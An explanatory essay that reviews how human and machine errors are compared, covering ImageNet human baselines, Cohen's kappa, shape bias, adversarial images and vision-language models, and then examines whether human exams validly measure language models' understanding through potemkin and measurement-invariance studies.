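ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Starting in 2010, researchers entered programs in an annual competition to sort its pictures into 1,000 categories, including 118 breeds of dog. The usual measure was *top-5 error*, the share of pictures for which none of a program's five guesses matched the label.

The organisers also tested two people, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). One was Andrej Karpathy, who had written the labelling interface. He practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 more at about one a minute, with 13 examples of every category on hand. On those 1,500 pictures, his error was 5.1 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014. The other annotator practised on only 100 pictures and had an error of 12 percent on a sample of 258.

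Karpathy's 5.1 percent became the standard human baseline. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* described a system built by Microsoft researchers that had an error of 4.94 percent. Microsoft announced that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" at this task, but the paper warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general. The date of the milestone also depended on the choice of annotator, since the best entries of 2013, with an error of between 11 and 12 percent, would already have beaten the other annotator.

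Karpathy and GoogLeNet had trouble with different pictures. About 37 percent of Karpathy's errors were confusions between similar animals, such as breeds of dog, and 24 percent came from not realising that the right category existed. About 21 percent of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and 13 percent involved photo filters. Karpathy never missed a picture because the object was small or thin.

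In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) repeated the comparison with five people, all co-authors of the paper. Any correct answer counted when a picture had several, since a photograph of a desk may also show a screen and a mug. After long training, the five labelled 2,000 pictures, half from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the co-authors had collected for an earlier study by closely following the original procedure. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of the people and two of the models.

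| Labeller | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate person on ImageNet | 97.3 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 |
| Least accurate person | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Best model (FixRes) | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| ResNet-50, a common older model | 84.2 | 75.7 | 82.5 | 72.8 |

FixRes beat two of the five people on the original pictures and lost to all five on the new ones. No person's accuracy changed by more than one percentage point between the two sets, while the models' accuracy fell by between five and eight points. A human-level score on ImageNet therefore did not guarantee a human-level score even on a close copy of it. Only two pictures were missed by all five people and all 72 models in the study. Every person missed the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while every model missed the same 27, of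 which 19 showed objects such as a cup or a nail.

These results are now dated. By 2022 the best models had passed 97 percent on a part of ImageNet with several accepted answers per picture. *When does dough become a bagel?* reviewed the remaining mistakes and found that nearly half were not mistakes, although 40 percent were obviously wrong to human reviewers. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, estimate that about 12 percent of the original labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong and that a third of the pictures have more than one valid label. With corrected labels, the accuracy of multimodal language models rose by 5 to 6 percent, so the old labels had understated their ability. At this level, a small difference in score between a person and a model may be due more to the labels than to a difference in ability.

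### Agreement, chance and Cohen's kappa

*Error consistency* is agreement between two decision makers on which items they get right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone predict. Researchers usually measure it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic from the social sciences.

*Observed agreement* is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong:

p_obs = (number both right + number both wrong) / (number of items)

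Two accurate classifiers will agree on most items even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors fall independently, the *agreement expected by chance* is

p_exp = a·b + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

A kappa of 1 means that a person and a model get exactly the same items wrong. A kappa of 0 means that they share as many errors as chance predicts, and a negative kappa means that they share fewer.

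Suppose two classifiers label 1,000 images and each gets 100 wrong. Both have an accuracy of 0.9, so p_exp = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

| Errors in common | Images both get right | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 810 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 20 | 820 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 860 | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 900 | 1.00 | 1 |

Accuracy is 90 percent in every row, so a leaderboard would show four identical ties.

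Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. Suppose two classifiers are equally accurate, and one copies some of its outcomes from the other and handles the rest independently. Kappa is the share it would have to copy to produce the observed agreement. In the third row, copying 56 percent of the outcomes reproduces about 56 of the 100 errors, and about four more match by chance.

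The 2014 counts allow the same calculation for Karpathy and GoogLeNet. Both failed on the same 30 of the 1,500 pictures, when about five shared failures would be expected by chance. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.30. Whether this is high or low depends on the kappa between two people.

### People and convolutional networks

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used agreement between people as the standard for machines. They compared people with 16 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, and with CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then chose one of 16 broad categories, such as cat, car or chair.

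People and networks were both right about 96 percent of the time on ordinary photographs, which left few errors to compare, so most of the study used silhouettes, line drawings and *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. One might show the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, and the shape counts as the right answer. Ten people each labelled 1,280 cue-conflict images, with the following results.

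| Pair | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet (2012) and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S was then the leading model on Brain-Score, a benchmark of resemblance to the brain, but its errors were almost the same as those of an ordinary network. CORnet-S's highest kappa with any person was below the lowest kappa between two people. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on cue-conflict images or line drawings.

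The first sign of convergence came a year later in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), which compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, using 85,120 human responses. The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. People again had only 200 milliseconds to view each picture, and might have done better with longer.

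On twelve sets of pictures, including ones with noise, false colours or rotation, the more accurate models made errors no more like people's than the less accurate ones did. On the other five sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflicts and blurred pictures), the more accurate models' errors were more like people's. Models trained on very large collections did best on these five. One of them, CLIP, had learned to match 400 million pictures with their captions, and its errors on sketches were more consistent with people's errors than with those of standard models.

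Some of the remaining gap may come from fine detail that people cannot use in a fifth of a second. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) blurred the pictures before showing them to a large CLIP model, without retraining it. The model's average kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, which halved the gap between the previous best model and the agreement among people. The most effective blur roughly matched the eye's loss of sensitivity to fine detail at short viewing times. A low kappa can therefore reflect differences in what two observers can see as well as in how they interpret it.

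### Transformers, wrong labels and types of distortion

Vision transformers offered a way to test whether the convolutional design was to blame, as they had in Go. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared several of them with a ResNet on cue-conflict images. The transformers' errors were more consistent with people's, as measured by kappa.

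Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person calls a picture of a car a "truck" and a model calls it a "dog", that counts as agreement because both are wrong. Tuli and colleagues therefore also compared the full pattern of mistakes. With 16 categories there are 240 possible confusions (16 true categories times 15 wrong answers). They calculated the share of each observer's errors that fell on each confusion, then measured the distance between the human and machine distributions. By this measure the ResNet was closer to people than the transformers were. The distance did not correlate with kappa across the models they tested.

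Five years later, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used both kinds of measure and added a correction for difficulty. They reanalysed the 2021 human data, in which distortions come in several strengths. Strength 3 of blur and strength 3 of noise may not be equally hard, so they placed all 65 distorted conditions on one scale, according to how much each hurt human accuracy:

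Δ = (mean L with the distortion − mean L without it) / (standard deviation of L without it)

Here L is log(a / (1 − a)), where a is a person's accuracy. The conditions fell into four groups. Xu and colleagues left the hardest group out of the comparison with models because people were only guessing in it, and agreement between guessers is uninformative.

People agreed with each other about equally across types of moderate distortion, but their agreement varied more between types when the distortion was severe. When contrast was reduced, people still agreed strongly about which pictures were hard but rarely gave the same wrong answer. In almost every comparison, one person's errors predicted another person's better than any model's errors did.

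The ranking of the models depended on how badly the pictures were distorted. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks were closer to people than transformers were, and under severe distortion the order reversed. Convolutional networks had a kappa near zero with people on heavily blurred or noisy pictures but held up well under low contrast. Models trained on pictures and text together, such as CLIP, were among the closest to people at both levels. So the answer to the question in Tuli and colleagues' title, whether convolutional networks or transformers are more like human vision, depends on the measure and on the severity of the distortion.

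### Noise, unequal accuracy and bad labels

Kappa estimates are also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated experiments and found that with 400 trials, the 95 percent confidence interval spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier, and an accuracy of around 75 percent so that there are enough errors to compare. When they recalculated the 2021 results with confidence intervals, the gap between people and machines remained, but many of the differences between models did not, and every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'.

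In the 2014 data, Karpathy and the other annotator labelled 204 of the same pictures and both failed on five. That gives a kappa of about 0.23, lower than the 0.30 between Karpathy and GoogLeNet. The sample is too small to conclude that Karpathy saw more like GoogLeNet than like another person. If Karpathy had missed just two more of the pictures that the other annotator missed, their kappa would have been 0.32.

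Unequal accuracy also limits kappa. Suppose a person misses 10 pictures out of 100 and a model misses 50. Even if the model misses all 10 of the pictures the person missed, kappa is only 0.2. A model that never makes a mistake has a kappa of 0 with any person who sometimes does. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) argues that this limit explains at least part of the low agreement between people and models in earlier work.

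Kappa falls when a model misses pictures that people find easy, but also when a model correctly names a dog breed that people confuse with another. A low kappa therefore doesn't measure how many non-human failures a model makes. Someone who wants to rely on a model needs separate counts of the two cases. Karpathy was right on 72 pictures that GoogLeNet missed, and GoogLeNet was right on 46 that Karpathy missed. Only the 72 could be non-human failures, and some of those may have been hard for other people.

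Wrong labels exaggerate both the similarity between people's and models' errors and the number of model failures. When a person and a model both give the true answer but the label is wrong, the scoring counts a shared error, which raises kappa. A collection of pictures that models appear to get wrong will also include pictures with bad labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 percent of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a set of pictures that are difficult for models, have a wrong label. Testing people on the same pictures would expose many of these cases, since people would appear to fail on them too.

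### Texture and other shortcuts

Kappa can show that a model's errors differ from people's, but finding out why requires pictures designed to separate two possible explanations. A *shortcut* is a rule that works on the training and test pictures but fails on pictures from elsewhere, such as classifying a skin lesion as malignant because there is a ruler beside it. For networks trained on ImageNet, the best-known shortcut is texture. A network can classify most ImageNet pictures correctly from small patches of fur, feathers or metal, so it can do well without learning the overall shape of a cat.

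Cue-conflict images reveal which of the two a model uses. Researchers keep only the answers that match either the shape or the texture and calculate

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People score about 0.96 on shape bias. Standard convolutional networks mostly follow texture. In the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, training on more data or with other methods moved several models towards shape, but not to the human level. The large CLIP model that Wolff and colleagues tested scored 0.60. Blurring its input steadily raised the score, because blur removes texture before it removes shape. Imagen, an image generator that researchers have also used as a classifier, scores 0.99, which Wolff and colleagues attribute largely to the model shrinking every picture to 64 by 64 pixels.

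A human-like shape bias does not guarantee human-like behaviour. The shape-bias formula discards every answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, so a model could score highly by getting a few shapes right and giving unrelated answers the rest of the time. Tuli and colleagues also trained their models further on rotated, blurred and recoloured pictures. This increased the ResNet's shape bias but made its errors less consistent with people's.

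*A Rigorous Behavior Assessment of CNNs Using a Data-Domain Sampling Regime* (2025) compared people with convolutional networks at judging the ratio between two bars in a chart. The networks' average error was 0.013 and people's was 0.056, but their errors on individual cases were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The networks outperformed people in every condition except those that used values outside the range of the training data. Testing only within that range would have made the networks look superhuman at reading bar charts, without showing where their advantage ended.

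### Adversarial images

Blur and noise affect pictures without regard to which model is looking at them. An *adversarial image* is one that somebody has altered to make a particular model fail, often so slightly that a person notices nothing. If a model f correctly gives a picture x the label y, the attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with no pixel value changing by more than ε

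where ε is a small limit. An attacker with access to the network can calculate how each pixel affects the output and adjust all of them in the harmful direction at once. Like the cyclic attack in Go, this measures worst-case performance.

The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which a network learns from attacked pictures as well as ordinary ones. The 2021 study included five such networks, and the more strongly a network had trained against attacks, the worse it handled random distortions. Turning pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 percent. The training also made the networks rely more on shape, as people do, but it gave them a new weakness that people would find strange.

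People are not completely immune to adversarial images, even though these look like the clearest case of a non-human failure. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues altered images in ways that fooled many different networks. The alterations also shifted people's answers when they saw the images for less than a tenth of a second. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues found that alterations designed to fool networks also biased people's choices when they compared two pictures, for instance to say which looked more like a cat.

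In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given to adversarial images. Some of these images are patterns that look meaningless but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. In eight experiments with five sets of images, people picked the machine's label over the alternatives more often than chance would predict.

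These findings suggest that networks and people are sensitive to some of the same patterns, which counts against the idea that the alterations are pure noise that only a machine could respond to. But a slight bias in a forced choice is a much smaller effect than a confident wrong answer, and someone with time to look at an altered photograph of a cat will still call it a cat. Guessing a machine's answer from a short list is also different from making the same mistake. Most failures on adversarial images are therefore still non-human in the sense used here, although people may be able to predict some of them.

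### Vision-language models on simple tasks

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 vision models on four simple tasks for which human data already existed. Thirty of them were *vision-language models*, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words, as current chatbots do. These included models as recent as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

One task was to name the object in a black silhouette, choosing from 16 options. The study used 80 silhouettes and the answers of the ten people from the earlier experiments, who had been right 72 percent of the time. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people. Pairs of people had an average error consistency (kappa) of 0.489, and only four of those 34 models were as consistent with people. These four had kappas between 0.54 and 0.59, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The median kappa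 of the other 30 was 78 percent of the human figure, although several of them were as accurate as those four.

This is the strongest evidence so far that a machine can be more accurate than people and still make mistakes on the same images. It conflicts with Xu and colleagues' conclusion that no model approaches human agreement, though they tested older models on a wider range of distortions. But the test used only 80 pictures, far below the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend. People saw each silhouette for 200 milliseconds, so the accuracy comparison applies only to people judging at a glance. The silhouettes had also been public for years, so some models may have trained on them.

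The other tasks tested how models group things. In one, the model saw three objects and had to pick the odd one out, and the most common human choice counted as correct. Always choosing the same position would have scored 39 percent, and none of the seven small open models did better. Ten of the 23 closed commercial models, including the smallest, GPT-5 Nano, beat the best of the older image classifiers and encoders. Results were much the same on a similar task with three colours, where only three of the open models beat the equivalent guessing score. Closed models from the same company sometimes differed widely on the colour task.

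In the last task, models counted the groups of points in a scatterplot, each group a different colour. People can keep track of somewhere between 6 and 12 colours, and no model family showed the same limit. The smallest open model, SmolVLM-256M, was right on only 12.5 percent of the plots. The comparison is rough because nobody had collected people's answers on these plots, but some of the plots contained only two colours, well within the number people can track.

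Many of the failures reported in the older literature have disappeared from the best models. In the 2020 experiments, convolutional networks recognised 54 percent of silhouettes on average and people recognised 75 percent, but the best models now recognise more than people do. By 2021, the best models had also caught up with hurried human observers on most noisy, faded and recoloured pictures. Small open vision-language models still fail at basic grouping and counting, so whether a vision-language model can do these tasks depends on the model.

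Differences in which images people and models get wrong have lasted longer. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of new distortions for models trained on pictures from across the web, found kappas of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. Models rely on texture less than they did, but CLIP's shape bias of 0.60 shows that some of that reliance remains. The silhouette and grouping tests do not show whether adversarial images still fool the newest models, because they used pictures that nobody had altered to exploit a particular model.

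## Test validity, and what a passed human exam shows about a language model

The vision experiments compared people and models picture by picture. Language models more often get a single score on an exam written for people. Whether a pass is good evidence that the model understands the subject depends on the test's *validity*, the extent to which it measures what people use it to measure. Validity can differ between groups of test-takers. A written test of traffic rules in English measures knowledge of the rules well for fluent English speakers, but for everyone else it also partly measures their English.

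### Why a few questions are enough for a person

A haiku, as English-speaking schools usually teach it, is a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables. A teacher could ask endless questions about haiku, but a student who gives the right definition and a couple of good examples will satisfy most teachers. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) explains why this is reasonable. People could in theory misunderstand haiku in a vast number of ways, but only a few ever occur, and they have a clear structure. Someone who thinks the middle line should have eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two well-chosen questions will expose the mistake.

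Exam writers look for questions that catch the mistakes students make. They have little use for a question that every student gets right, because it doesn't help them tell who understands the material. If a language model makes mistakes that no student makes, the exam writers may have left out the questions that would have caught them.

### Keystone sets and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues make this argument precise. For a given concept, let X be the set of all strings (pieces of text) relevant to it, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

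f : X → {0, 1}

where 1 means that a string is valid under that interpretation and 0 means that it is not. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have. A *keystone set* is a minimal set S of strings from X such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

So a person who gets everything in the keystone set right must have the correct interpretation. A model has *potemkin understanding* if its interpretation agrees with f\* on a whole keystone set but differs from f\* elsewhere. Each string where the two differ is a *potemkin*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

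As a toy example, suppose people only ever understand "haiku" in one of three ways: correctly, as a poem with a 5-8-5 pattern, or as any three lines with 17 syllables in total. The table shows how people with each interpretation, and an imaginary model, would classify four poems.

| Syllables in the poem | Correct | "5-8-5" | "Any 17 syllables" | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
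| 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6-6-5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4-7-5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 5-7-5 and 6-6-5 poems form a keystone set, because any person who classifies both correctly must have the correct interpretation of haiku. The model also classifies both correctly but accepts the 4-7-5 poem, which is a potemkin. An examiner would have no reason to include that poem in a test for people, since even people with a mistaken idea of haiku reject it.

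Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that a keystone set is a valid test of a model's understanding if F_l = F_h, meaning that models can misunderstand the concept in exactly the ways people can. This is stricter than necessary, because the test would also be valid if every wrong interpretation a model might hold produced a wrong answer to at least one item in the set, which is why adding the 4-7-5 poem would make the toy test valid for the toy model. In practice, nobody has a list of the ways language models misunderstand concepts, so nobody knows which questions to add. The condition plays the same role as premise 3 in the inference from score to reliability, and a score alone cannot establish either.

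Mancoridis and colleagues explicitly accept that a score predicts results on other questions from the same pool. A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of questions from AP exams, which American students take in secondary school, should get about 95 percent on another random sample. People need an assumption about potemkins only when they use the score to predict how the model will do at other tasks, which is usually why they wanted the score.

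### Measurement invariance

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before language models, when they wanted to use a test developed for one population on another. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) applies psychologists' methods to AI. Developers of a personality test write questions, give them to a sample of, say, English-speaking adults, check whether the answers vary together as the theory predicts, and revise the questions until the answers do. This work justifies interpreting only the scores of English-speaking adults.

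A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if members with the same level of the underlying trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. In a simple version, the score on question i is

X_i = α_i + λ_i · ξ + ε_i

where ξ is the trait, α_i is a baseline, λ_i is how strongly the score depends on the trait, and ε_i is noise. Researchers estimate α and λ separately for each group, and a significant difference counts against invariance. Suppose ξ is legal skill and the question comes from a bar exam. Among law graduates λ should be large. For a model that has memorised the question, α is high and λ is close to zero, so its mark is no evidence of legal skill even if it equals a graduate's.

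Sühr and colleagues show that a model can easily get a human-looking score by accident. On a common personality test with answers from 1 to 5, people's average scores are near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one sample. Some questions are scored in reverse, so a model that answers 5 to both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" gets a 5 and a 1, for an average of 3. Its extraversion score looks typically human, although its answers contradict each other.

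*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how to check psychometric tests before relying on them. Researchers can reword the questions to see whether the answers stay the same, check whether scores on related tests correlate as they do in people, and compare the scores with the model's behavior in realistic tasks. According to Sühr and colleagues, tests of sexism, racism and morality failed the last of these checks.

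Exams are easier to defend as tests of a model than personality tests, because a model that solves an equation has at least solved that equation. Sühr and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models trained on the same data, and that comparisons with people can be informative, but they want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specific to AI. Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that, without measurement invariance, a model's score doesn't have the meaning it has for a person. The score may still have some other meaning, which researchers can establish by checking what it predicts.

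### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 for potemkins. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), 9 ideas from game theory (such as Nash equilibrium), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They treated the definition of a concept as its keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time, and the researchers then tested whether they could use them in three ways.

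In *classification*, the model judged whether something was an example of the concept. The literary examples included entries from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, and economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and took the majority verdict of three psychologists as the right answer. In *generation*, the model had to produce an example that met constraints, such as involving friendship, using dialogue and containing the word "gravity". In *editing*, the model had to complete or change an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

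GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but when asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it supplied "soft" to rhyme with "out". When asked separately, it seemed able to recognize that the two words do not rhyme. In another case, GPT-4o stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, then failed to name a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, which could be any length between 5 and 9.

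The *potemkin rate* is the share of questions a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. For classification, where guessing gets half the answers right, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled this share, so that a rate of 1 means guessing:

classification rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

The classification rate was doubled, so the overall rate of 0.55 means an accuracy of 1 − 0.55/2, or 72.5 percent. The rates for generation and editing, both 0.40 overall, were not doubled, so accuracy on those tasks was 60 percent.

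| Model | Classification rate, as published | Classification accuracy | Generation accuracy | Editing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 75.5% | 77% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 76.5% | 61% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 71.5% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 73.5% | 62% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 71.5% | 57% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 73% | 59% | 57% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 67% | 38% | 48% |
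| Overall | 0.55 | 72.5% | 60% | 60% |

Critics have complained that the doubling exaggerates the failures. Correcting for chance is normal (Cohen's kappa does it too), and the paper discloses it. But someone who sees a rate of 0.55 will probably think the models misclassified more than half of the examples, when they misclassified a little over a quarter. The doubling also makes classification look like the hardest of the three tasks, although overall accuracy was highest there. The version in the conference proceedings gives the overall classification rate as 0.44, but the seven rates above it average 0.55.

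The results by field don't fit a single gap between defining a concept and using it. On average, the models classified game theory examples with 79 percent accuracy but failed 71 percent of the time when generating them. The pattern reversed for psychological biases, where they agreed with the psychologists' verdicts only 65 percent of the time but got just 16 percent of their own examples wrong.

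Some of this may be due to the tasks themselves. One game theory task was to fill in a three-by-three payoff table, sometimes without repeating any number, so that it had an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. An economist could understand the concept perfectly and still make a mistake. Each model also had only one attempt per concept, so the 100 percent failure rates of Gemini and Qwen in game theory come from nine attempts at most. In the tasks on biases, whether a Reddit post exhibits "naive cynicism" is a matter of judgement, and an individual psychologist would presumably disagree with the majority sometimes.

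A definition alone may also be too weak a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues note that a student who can state the quadratic formula might not convince us that they understand it until we have seen them apply it a few times. They therefore simulated a stricter test, in which a model had to define the concept and classify up to four examples correctly. They counted the concept as understood if the model then answered ten more classification questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four extra examples. They call this gain modest, but ten correct answers is a demanding standard. A model with an independent 91 percent chance of getting each question right would answer all ten correctly only about 40 percent of the time.

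### Incoherence and self-grading

A model might fail to use a concept because it has a consistent but wrong idea of it, like the student who thinks a haiku follows a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or because it has no stable idea of it at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) write five true and five false examples of each concept. In separate queries, they then asked each model whether each of its own examples was an instance of the concept. The *incoherence score* is twice the share of examples that a model judged to be the opposite of what it had been asked to write. Scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.64 and averaged 0.22.

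They also devised an automated test that needs no human graders and works for any subject. It starts with a question from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects. If the model answers correctly, it writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them, and grades its own answers in a new query. Because a model might approve every answer, it also has to insert a subtle error into each one and grade the altered version. Every unexpected verdict counts as a potemkin. The average rate was 0.62, again a doubled figure, so 31 percent of the verdicts were unexpected.

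Mancoridis and colleagues describe this rate as a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, so the model has made a mistake about the concept. The test misses mistakes where the model approves its own wrong answer. In their example, Claude wrote a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather was the brother of the other's mother's grandfather. Claude correctly answered that the two were third cousins, then graded that answer as incorrect.

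The argument works only if every mistake counts as a misunderstanding, as it does under the formal definition, where a single wrong classification means that f differs from f\*. But by that standard hardly anyone understands any concept, because people who know a concept well still make occasional slips. The test also makes slips likely, because the model may write questions much harder than the one it started from, the inserted errors are meant to be subtle, and the grading instructions require both the reasoning and the answer to be completely correct. So 0.62 is better described as a rate of self-contradiction under strict grading than as a minimum rate of misunderstanding.

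Results for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, suggest that the two procedures measure different things. The table gives both results without the doubling.

| Model | Contradicted its own example | Unexpected verdict in the automated test |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 1.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 2% | 25% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 8% | 33% |
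| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL | 6.5% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | 9.5% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |

o3-mini almost never contradicted its own examples but gave an unexpected verdict a third of the time in the automated test. GPT-4o was far less coherent and did better in the automated test. Across the nine models the two results have a correlation of about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative relationship, but if both procedures measured how well a model understands concepts, the correlation should be clearly positive.

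The paper doesn't explain the pattern. Reasoning models might write harder questions, or grade more strictly and reject a correct answer over a flaw in its reasoning. They might also be worse at inserting errors or at detecting them. Separate results for the original and altered answers would help to decide between these explanations, since an overly strict grader would reject too many originals and a grader that misses errors would approve too many altered answers.

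### Whether people can use what they define

The study's largest gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues respond to the worry that people might fail the tasks too with examples of mistakes that people who understand the concept would not make. They picked those examples for this purpose, so the examples cannot show how common such mistakes are.

The framework assumes that people who pass a keystone can use the concept. But people can memorise a definition for an exam without being able to do much with it. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren’t people* says it is usually safe to infer knowledge or skill from a person's exam score, but concedes that academic exams do not always reflect students' true abilities.

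By definition, no person who misinterprets a concept can pass a keystone set for it. If many people define "naive cynicism" correctly but misjudge the Reddit posts because they misunderstand it, then the definition is not a keystone, and the models' mistakes on those posts are not potemkins. A human baseline on the same questions is therefore needed to establish that the definitions are keystones, and it would also show how many of the models' mistakes are ones people don't make.

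The answer probably varies by concept. Someone who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme and knows that "soft" doesn't rhyme with "out" is very unlikely to use it as the rhyme, but someone who can define a bias might well disagree with three psychologists about whether a stranger's post shows it. The 27.5 percent error rate in classification probably includes both kinds of mistake, in unknown proportions.

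Even without a human baseline, the study shows that a correct definition was weak evidence that these models could use a concept. They defined concepts correctly 94 percent of the time but used the same concepts correctly between 60 and 73 percent of the time. This gap is a good reason to test directly whether a model can use a concept.

### Newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the potemkin benchmark on newer models. The models in the study are now several generations old, so its rates should not be used to describe current systems.

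The closest successor, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. In each test, a model produces something with a stated property and then judges whether it has that property. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. Subtracting these scores from 1 converts them to the older incoherence scale, giving 0.11 and 0.33. Their average is 0.22, the same as in 2025. The exact match is a coincidence, because the concepts, prompts and models were different, but it gives no sign that the problem had gone away. Some models did much better, including GPT-5, which scored 0.96 and 0.91.

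In another test, the model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then solve the changed question. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, with a standard error of 0.16, which is indistinguishable from chance.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then tested whether self-consistent models are more reliable, using medical mistakes that models had made and physicians had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the analysis adjusted for their accuracy on medical exam questions, which averaged 90 percent. In the fitted statistical model, moving from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of repeating a mistake. The relationship held only across models; within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The study covered ten models and had no experimental control, so the result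 is not evidence that consistency causes mistakes. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads could look consistent and also let errors through. Still, the result makes o3-mini's low incoherence score poor evidence of understanding.

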